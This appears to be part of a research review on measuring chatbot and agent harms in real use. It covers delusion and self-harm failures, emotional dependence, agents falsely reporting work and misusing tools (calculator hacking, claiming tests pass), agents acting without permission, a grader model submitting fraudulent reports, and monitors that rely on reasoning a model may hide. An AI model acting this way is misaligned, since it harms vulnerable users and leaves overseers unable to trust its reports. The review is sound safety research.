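The experiment on conversation length matters most for designing other tests. The researchers kept the final exchanges the same and added earlier messages from the same conversation. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% with 350 more messages. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional content by about four percentage points and expressions of attachment by about six, even after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved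 that way. They found no clear effect on flattery.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation in the logs, because the user's latest messages stayed the same while the history changed. Tests with short conversations can therefore understate the rate of some of the most serious failures. Privacy makes it difficult to test with longer ones. The researchers could not reliably remove identifying details from the longer histories, so they have not released them.

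*DelusionEval* also draws on only 18 people, who contributed between 3 and 99 passages each, although leaving out any one of them did not reverse the main comparisons between models. Its judge uses the labelling prompts from the study of the logs, and those prompts often produced false alarms. Most of the earlier replies in each conversation came from GPT-4o, so the test measures whether a model can pull back from a situation that another model helped create. A newer model might never have let the conversation get that far, or might have led the user in a different direction.

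Simulated users avoid that last problem, because the tested model takes part from the start. MIT Media Lab's *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis* describes a study in which language models played people based on 18 publicly reported cases of psychosis, depression and other conditions. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language increased over extended conversations, and that giving the chatbot a running score of this language could reduce or reverse the increase. The chatbot was therefore able to respond differently. But the simulated patients in the Oxford trial behaved much more uniformly than real people, and simulated users in a delusional state may do the same.

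*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that safety tests should follow the whole course of a conversation, because the risk builds up over days or weeks. Researchers can't ethically ask vulnerable people to spend weeks with a chatbot that may make them ill, so they will probably need both simulated users, to follow a model over a long conversation, and real histories, to check whether it responds the same way to what people actually write. For OpenAI's models, the two methods already broadly agree. Bergson and colleagues cite simulation studies in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in extended conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusional premise.

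## Emotional dependence and decisions handed to the assistant

The delusion logs came only from people who reported harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar risks in about 1.5 million randomly sampled consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They also counted conversations in which people let Claude judge right and wrong for them or make their personal decisions.

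### Three kinds of risk

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers rated each conversation's potential for these harms. They used Clio to describe groups of similar conversations:

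- **Distorted beliefs.** Users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were spying on them. Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED".
- **Distorted value judgements.** Users asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, without asking what they themselves wanted from the relationship.
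- **Actions not one's own.** Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, with emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before sending. Users seemed to send them almost unchanged and came back for the next one.

A model rated each kind from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, failing to correct a minor error counted as mild, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. The rates below come from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

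| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions not one's own | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Handing over actions is the most common kind at the moderate level and the least common at the severe level. This is partly because a severe rating required someone to hand over many decisions in several areas of life.

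The rates also depend on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software came up in about 40% of conversations, so a chatbot that people use less for coding could have a much higher overall rate even if it behaved like Claude.

The researchers also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Severe emotional attachment appeared in about one in 1,200 and severe reliance in about one in 2,500. Some attached users kept "memory files" of anniversaries and shared history, and one group of reliant users asked questions like whether to shower or eat first. The potential for harm mostly rose with the severity of each condition.

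### How far to trust the rates

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233. To check the ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a judge that always answered "mild" would fail it only when the person chose "severe".

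False alarms are a bigger concern. A rate of one in 1,300 is about 1,150 conversations, or 1% of those Opus rated. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of them as severe for distorted beliefs, false alarms could account for nearly the whole count, and a check of 50 conversations is far too small to rule that out. The vivid group descriptions make it unlikely that most cases are false, though Sharma and colleagues found that these descriptions didn't always match the transcripts. They warn against treating the rates as precise. The large differences between subjects are probably more reliable than any single rate.

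### Evidence that people acted and regretted it

Sharma and colleagues distinguish the potential for harm from actual harm. They draw a comparison with a doctor, whose great influence over a patient's decisions does harm only if the doctor uses it badly. To find actual harm, they looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

The researchers found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and signs that they had acted on Claude's drafts or advice in 0.018% (about 270). Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Those who had adopted false beliefs mostly expressed no regret, even after ending relationships or losing money. The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement.

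They consider these rates a likely lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. But they had only a handful of confirmed cases for checking the labels for actual harm, so false alarms could also make the rates too high. Regret also doesn't show that the chatbot caused the harm, because a person whose former partner blocks them may regret any message, including one they would have written themselves.

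People clearly act on advice from chatbots. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

### Why users' ratings don't catch the problem

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who relied on ratings could therefore repeat the mistake OpenAI made with its GPT-4o update.

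Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as a sign of such harm. Users who had adopted false beliefs, however, gave above-average ratings.

Developers often train chatbots using a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are expected to like them. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations in which a user wanted validation or a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a harmful reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of them. The share of selected replies that took over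 the user's judgement barely changed as the sets grew. It would have fallen if the model had reliably scored such replies below the others.

In one example, a user with a report due had not eaten by 1 p.m. and asked the assistant to "just decide for me". A reply that told the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45 scored 0.838. A reply with similar advice that ended by asking what sounded doable scored −0.139. The researchers' grader, another Claude model, classified the first reply as disempowering, although the user seems very unlikely to regret eating lunch. The grader also sometimes classified similar replies differently for no apparent reason. The experiment therefore shows that this preference model doesn't guard against replies that take over users' decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the model gives harmful replies higher scores.

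Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for the high ratings. Users may be rating how satisfied they feel in the moment rather than what serves their longer-term interests, or they may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. The researchers don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to let others decide. Anthropic also stresses that users were "voluntarily ceding" their judgement and usually asked for the verdict or script they received.

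This affects whether the behaviour counts as misalignment, because a user who is still glad weeks later that Claude made the decision has endorsed it on reflection. Asking the same users again after a few weeks would help separate the two explanations. It would also help to know how they would have rated a different reply, which the logs can't show.

### How self-selection can look like harm

Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely and chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely people use a chatbot heavily, perhaps because they have nobody else to talk to, but only a tenth of the others do.

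| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people | 100 | 100 |
| Other people | 80 | 720 |
| Share who are lonely | 56% | 12% |

Heavy users are more than four times as likely as light users to be lonely, even though the chatbot has no effect on loneliness in this example. If researchers had assigned heavy or light use at random, about 20% of each group would have been lonely.

In Sharma and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance showed a user whose human support had collapsed. The chatbot may have replaced that support, or the user may have turned to the chatbot after losing it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower wellbeing, but that alone doesn't show which came first. Measuring loneliness at the start of a study helps, but it doesn't account for later events, such as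 a divorce that leads someone both to become lonelier and to chat more.

### Platform logs and a trial by OpenAI and MIT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used both platform logs and a randomised trial. Automatic classifiers searched more than three million logged conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. Among the 4,076 users who answered a survey, those who called ChatGPT a friend tended to have more conversations with these cues.

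The cues came mostly from a small group. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most had them rarely or never, but a few had them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users could hide serious dependence among those few.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, of whom 981 finished. They asked each person to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice.

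The two methods produced different results for voice. In an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers assigned people to use voice, they found no clear sign that it led to more emotional conversations. They concluded that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. That is the most likely explanation, but the results may also differ because the experiment used a short daily task, which is quite different from ordinary use.

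The trial's results on wellbeing are harder to interpret. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users who spent the same time on it. But voice users chatted for longer, averaging 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.35 for text. Comparing people with equal time partly undoes the random assignment, because people who chat for six minutes a day by text may differ from those who do so by voice.

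People who used ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so self-selection could also explain this. Phang and colleagues found that people with less social contact at the start used it slightly more. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.217, so time accounted for less than 5% of the variation.

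The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became less lonely but socialised less, and Fang and colleagues say holidays or the season could explain both changes. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app for students, shows why such a group is necessary. Loneliness fell over the semester even among students without the app, though it fell faster among those with it, so looking only at the app's users would have exaggerated its benefit.

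### Later and larger trials

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship with the user. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

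At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, people with warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. This is experimental evidence that early ratings can overstate how much people will like a model later, and it supports the first of Sharma and colleagues' explanations.

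Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, which they treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one. The pattern, which isn't a clinical diagnosis, appeared in 23% of all participants. Warmth made no measurable difference to emotional or social health after four weeks. People assigned to talk about emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to talk about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

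Researchers can study how using AI at all affects established users by taking it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

Participants who stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Their emotional state did not measurably improve. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they asked relatives or colleagues for help instead. The effect on loneliness was no larger for people who had used AI for more hours a day, so the trial doesn't support the claim that heavier use does more harm.

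The result is less certain than one would expect from a randomised study. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who dropped out differed in loneliness, that could explain part of such a small effect, although the researchers found similar results after adjusting for dropouts. The finding also concerns the effect of having an assistant at all, which can occur even when the assistant does nothing wrong. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling their mother may miss a conversation with her.

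Zhao and colleagues' results are compatible with Kirk and colleagues'. Everyone in Kirk and colleagues' main comparison used a chatbot, so it could test the effect of warmth but not of chatbot use itself. Using a chatbot may slightly reduce contact with other people, regardless of the chatbot's manner.

Other experiments have found benefits, at least in the short term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews studies in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness for up to about a week. In another study it reviews, daily texting with a randomly assigned person helped more than daily texting with a chatbot.

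Whether people choose to use a chatbot may change how it affects them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a 28-day ChatGPT trial in which emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations when researchers assigned personal topics, but 9.6% when people chose their own. Random assignment therefore leads many people to have emotional conversations they would not have sought, and the average result may not apply to people who would seek them.

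### Three ways to look for a cause

| Method | What it keeps the same | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomising people | The people in each group, on average | Whether an assistant changed people's lives | Artificial use and dropouts |
| Comparing periods before and after a model change | The product and many of its users | Whether a problem grew or shrank in real use | Users and their requests change too |
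| Giving another model the same conversation prefix | Everything written up to that point | Whether another model would have replied differently | No user receives the new reply |

Sharma and colleagues' data show how difficult the before-and-after comparison can be. In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the timing alone doesn't establish that the new models caused the increase.

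But the increase continued over several months, whereas a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Personal subjects became more common, but that can't fully explain the increase because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. Better models may also have made fewer simple errors for people to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those they rated. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

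An A/B test makes this comparison much stronger, because both groups of users live through the same holidays and news. The test would have to measure something better than approval, such as whether people still stood by a decision a month later. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, which would limit the test to volunteers.

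Replaying a prefix is faster and puts nobody at risk. Researchers could take a conversation in which Claude scripted someone's romantic messages, stop it just before the first script, and ask several models to continue. They should include the original model, as *DelusionEval* did with GPT-4o. If only the original model writes the script, its own behaviour probably contributes to the result. If all the models do, the user's request may be enough to produce the script, or the models may share a fault.

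A clear difference between models would not show whether the script harmed anyone. To find out, researchers could recruit people who already ask a chatbot to make such decisions and randomly assign them either an assistant that writes the message or one that first asks what they want to say. After a month, the researchers could ask both groups whether they had sent the message and, if so, whether they were glad they had.

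## False reports of work done and misused tools

Once an assistant can search the web, run code or edit files, it can also falsely claim to have done so. The user may see only the final message, which can look the same whether or not the assistant did the work.

### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

In calculator hacking, as described earlier, GPT-5.1 did arithmetic in its browser tool but behaved as if it had searched the web. Suppose someone asks what twelve nights in a mid-priced Lisbon hotel would cost. In this invented example:

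1. The model recalls a price of €110 a night from its training.
2. It opens the browser tool, which is there to find and read web pages, but enters only "12 × 110".
3. The tool returns 1,320.
4. The model tells the user that, according to its search, the stay will cost about €1,320.

The multiplication is correct, but the model hasn't looked up any hotel prices. The user will probably trust the figure more than they would trust a guess, and may plan a trip around it.

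An ordinary test could easily miss this. A maths test marks the answer, and a test of tool use may check only that the model called the browser. To catch the problem, a grader has to compare the model's input to the tool with its reply to the user. OpenAI had no category for that mismatch when it released GPT-5.1.

Williams and colleagues show that OpenAI could have found calculator hacking before release. An automated audit picked it out in a later deployment simulation with GPT-5.1. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 did it about as often in reply to WildChat conversations as in real use, so ordinary requests were enough to trigger it. Williams and colleagues don't report how anyone first noticed the behaviour or what in the model's training caused it.

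### The related behaviours that OpenAI tracks

Calculator hacking is now one of 20 categories that OpenAI measures in ChatGPT's traffic. Eleven cover harmful content, such as sexual material or the encouragement of delusions. Five others cover false accounts of what the model did or knows. The examples here are invented.

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Claiming work that was not done | The assistant proofreads the first ten pages of a report and says it has corrected all forty |
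| Promising background work | It says it will keep working and have the answer in an hour, but it does nothing after sending the reply |
| Lying about tools | A web page fails to load, and it summarises the page anyway |
| Hiding uncertainty | It finds two conflicting dates for a deadline and gives one without mentioning the other |
| Inventing facts | It notes in its reasoning that it is making up a page number, then gives the number as real |

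The remaining three behaviors are claiming to have had experiences in the physical world, asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, and reasoning about being in a test.

OpenAI counts a reply as inventing facts only if the model's own reasoning indicates that the information isn't true, a much narrower definition than the usual one. A model that gives a wrong date because it learned the wrong date lacks knowledge, so its reply isn't counted. By this definition, GPT-5.4 invented facts in about 0.3% of its replies. The definition separates misalignment from ordinary error, but applying it requires access to the model's reasoning, which outside researchers rarely have.

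### Misunderstanding an instruction or misreporting the result

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to "clean up the test files", meaning that it should fix their formatting. The agent deletes six files it considers out of date and says so. It has misunderstood the request, but its report is accurate, so the developer can restore the files. If the agent instead fixes the formatting but claims, without running the tests, that they all pass, it has done what the developer asked and misreported the result.

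Researchers can distinguish false reports from failures to follow instructions by comparing the request, the log of the agent's actions and its final report. The agent misunderstood or ignored an instruction if its actions don't match the request, and it misreported its work if the report doesn't match the actions.

Instructions can also contradict each other. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only in an internal channel, while the instructions for the benchmark it was working on said to publish them. The model published them, which broke an explicit limit, but OpenAI's account of this case mentions no false report.

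Misunderstandings and false reports also need different remedies. Asking before deleting files would prevent many misunderstandings, but an agent that asked too often would be seeking needless confirmation, which OpenAI also tracks. Asking doesn't help with false reports, which someone has to check against the log.

### Where the evidence on agents comes from

Most field evidence on agents concerns programming, because coding agents log every action and some developers publish their logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had installed a recording tool. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined an earlier release of that collection with chat histories that developers had exported with a program called SpecStory and published alongside their code. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and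 colleagues, 2026) used the logs that the code-sharing site GitHub displays for its cloud agents on public projects, so it did not need volunteers.

Two other sources are based on incidents. *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* (oracore.dev) summarises a study of transcripts that users posted on X, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the cases OpenAI has published about its own agents.

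| Source | Selection | Count | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Developers who opted in to public logging | Almost 18,000 sessions, over 700 projects | Abandoned work |
| Tang and colleagues | Opt-in logs and published chat histories | 20,574 sessions, 1,639 projects | Failures that users didn't object to |
| Richards and colleagues | Public GitHub projects with at least 10 stars | 635,886 sessions, 40,565 projects | Agents other than GitHub's Copilot |
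| Study reported by oracore.dev | Transcripts that users posted on X, October 2025 to March 2026 | 698 incidents from over 180,000 transcripts | Failures too dull to post |
| OpenAI's list, reported by Forlini | Cases the company chose to publish | 19 by 16 October 2026 | Cases it missed or left out |

None of the session collections represents developers in general. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) compared 1,000 longer sessions from each of three public collections, including SWE-chat and SpecStory, and found a different mix of planning and execution in each.

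### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded almost half of them for weak evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

In 38.3% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit constraint, such as an instruction to keep a change small. In 27.0% it misread what the developer wanted, and in 22.6% it gave an inaccurate report of its own work. An episode could have more than one label, and 27.6% of the inaccurate reports also involved a broken constraint. Developers contributed to many of the misreadings, 44.1% of which followed a request that left out something important.

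The 22.6% is not a rate of lying, because it includes cases where an agent described a feature as working and the developer then found it broken, and some of those were probably honest mistakes. It also leaves out every false report that the developer believed.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes, while the number of episodes per user message fell. The growing share therefore doesn't show that agents misreported more often, since coding errors may have declined faster than inaccurate reports did.

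In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only time or trust, but in 11 the damage was hard to reverse.

Objections are also a normal part of directing an agent. In SWE-chat, users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns, yet an LLM judge gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. That share is probably too high for coding work as a whole, because the recording tool links sessions to saved code and can miss abandoned ones. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 30% of all sessions were missing and had failed completely, the average score would fall from 73.2 to 51.2.

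### Checking agents' reports against their logs

Researchers have to read the log to find false reports that nobody objected to. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their recorded actions, using an earlier release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

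Some of the reports contained false claims and weren't merely short. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. Another reported creating a request for colleagues to review its changes, but its log contained no such step. The further agents had departed from their stated plans, the more their reports described the plan instead of the work they had done. This doesn't prove that the agents intended to deceive, since a model may summarise its plan and its actual work as if they were the same.

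It is still unknown how often agents make false claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple text matching couldn't settle. In a sample of 99 such claims, the model judged 66 to be supported, but a check by hand found support for only 36. Because the model accepted far too many claims, the researchers drew no conclusions from its overall count. The hand-checked sample can't replace that count because it included only claims that text matching couldn't settle.

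### Incidents that users and OpenAI made public

Oracore.dev reports that the 698 incidents from X involved scheming or similar behaviour, and that such incidents rose fivefold in six months. They rose faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, so growing public interest probably doesn't explain all of the increase. But more people were also using agents, and nobody can turn the count into a failure rate without knowing how many sessions they ran.

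OpenAI's 19 cases run from January to 6 October 2026, and most date from May or June. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether it should go ahead. In the October case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

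These three cases arose in training or testing, so they are not field evidence in the sense used here. They show that such behavior can happen and, in some cases, how. OpenAI has also learned from real use. When it gave limited internal access to a model built for very long tasks, the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

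OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it did not disclose an incident in which its agents made thousands of edits to a German wiki forum, because it considered the incident "similar to the ones we'd shared". *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged it needed disclosure standards and published six reports under a new framework in September.

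*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection drawn mostly from public reports, leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It grades incidents for both overreach and deception, which helps distinguish overstepping from misreporting. Its compilers warn that much more severe incidents may be missing because companies did not report or never caught them.

### Why agents are harder to study than chatbots

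Sessions in AgentLogs average 45.6 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. To fit long sessions into GPT-5.4's input, Tang and colleagues cut the middle out of long agent turns, in some cases keeping only 500 characters. The labelling model therefore can't detect contradictions in the text they removed.

Much of the code is also confidential. Richards and colleagues describe one collection, from 43 developers, whose creators removed the prompts and the agents' output before release. Microsoft researchers studied 13.5 million coding conversations but published only totals. Neither source lets an outsider compare an agent's report with its actions. The collections that do come from public projects, where developers may be more careful about what they let an agent do.

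Some harm appears only after the session ends. In SWE-chat, an automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security weaknesses per line in sessions where agents wrote virtually all the code as in code people wrote themselves. Developers won't complain about a weakness that nobody has noticed. Even OpenAI, which has full records of its own agents, didn't learn of three of its June cases until August or September.

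Finally, many users don't read the steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers, who said they relied on spot checks instead of a full review. This also limits methods that depend on users' reactions. OpenAI uses reasoning models to find signs in a conversation that something went wrong, even when the user hasn't noticed. But if a developer reads "All tests pass" and closes the window, there is no reaction for the model to detect.

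## Bringing field findings into the laboratory before release

Deployment simulation gives a new model prefixes from real conversations with an older one, to try to catch failures before they reach any user. Williams and colleagues tested it on four successive ChatGPT models, and OpenAI now uses it alongside its other tests.

### The five steps

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent traffic with the old model and keep the conversation prefix for each.
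2. The new model writes the next reply to each of these prefixes, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the grading instructions for every kind. The share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast for the new model.
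5. After release, they apply the same instructions to the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose someone sent GPT-5.2 six messages about a disputed rental deposit, and the sample includes the fourth. GPT-5.4 receives the first three messages and GPT-5.2's replies, then answers the fourth. In early experiments, simulating several more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, so Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply.

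Freezing the instructions matters because a researcher who could reword them after release could make almost any forecast look right.

The audit in step 3 is the hardest part to verify. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more direct check on a related system that monitors coding agents. Staff removed known kinds of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, one at a time, and tested whether it still detected them. It rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4, but fewer than half at level 3, where they belonged. People mainly review cases at level 3 and above, so they might never have seen the rest.

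### How close the forecasts came

For a forecast rate *r*₁ and an observed rate *r*₂, Williams and colleagues define the error as

max(*r*₁/*r*₂, *r*₂/*r*₁)

which is the larger rate divided by the smaller. A perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the true rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2.

The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate later observed was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for this category and five more of the 20.

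| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of the forecast | Error if one assumes no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
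| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5 across the GPT-5 models. Lying about tools more than tripled, and the forecast was almost exactly right. A developer who had that forecast before release would have had time to act. Calculator hacking tripled, although the forecast was that it would nearly disappear.

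For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a problem will grow or shrink. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, which covers only harmful content. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were ties, because no model had failed any of the extremism prompts. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16. Most of these comparisons are retrospective, since only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome.

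For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their comparisons in advance. They scored each method by how probable the observed counts would be if its forecasts were true. The simulation scored better than the difficult prompts, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 4.7% of the time.

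This result is weaker than it looks. The forecasts that Williams and colleagues filed before GPT-5.4's release gave a p-value of 0.13. They then made the simulation more realistic and, still without having seen the outcomes, filed new forecasts that gave 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, which raised the value to 0.047. They say this final figure does not count as confirmation.

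The simulation failed its other registered test, which compared it with the assumption that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66). Its predictions were closer to the real rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but the score gives more weight to common failures, and its errors on inventing facts and calculator hacking outweighed its accuracy on lying about tools. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Assuming no change therefore works well when two models are similar, but it can never give a developer advance notice that a problem will get worse.

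OpenAI has begun to release models with forecasts of how often their replies will break its policies. In the GPT-5.5 card, it estimates that about 0.056% of the model's replies might break its harassment policy, without accounting for its other safeguards, and acknowledges that the method still has significant biases in places. Only OpenAI has the traffic needed to check the estimate, so outsiders depend on the company to report how accurate it was.

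### Why forecasts miss

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because people bring different requests to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues did another run in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own real traffic. Any difference between that run and the real rates comes from the setting, since the model and the requests are the same, while any difference between that run and the original forecast comes from the change in requests.

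The largest forecasting errors came mainly from the setting. With a perfect setting, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this, but only forecasts for later models can show how much it helped. In some categories the two kinds of error had partly cancelled out, so correcting one could make those forecasts worse.

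Forecasts also apply only to the kind of traffic in the sample. This sample excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

Rare disasters are missed because the sample is too small. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A larger sample would lower that limit, but it wouldn't help with requests that nobody has made yet. For example, if a new model is the first that can make payments, old conversations will contain few requests to pay for anything.

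The last weakness, which is harder to detect, is that the grader relies partly on the model's written reasoning to identify misalignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If a new model's reasoning contains less of this information, the grader will flag fewer replies even if the model behaves no better. The check after release would not expose this because it uses the same grader.

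### Agents that act on outside systems

Simulation is much harder for agents. One session can include hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems is also risky, because it might delete or leak data.

Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tool responses. They used about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's own employees and gave the simulating model four aids:

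- the record of the original session, so that the same command gets the same result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulating model can run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated version of the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is close to chance. An agent could still misbehave at different rates in the two settings, so the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on simulated versions of its own past sessions, and it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones.

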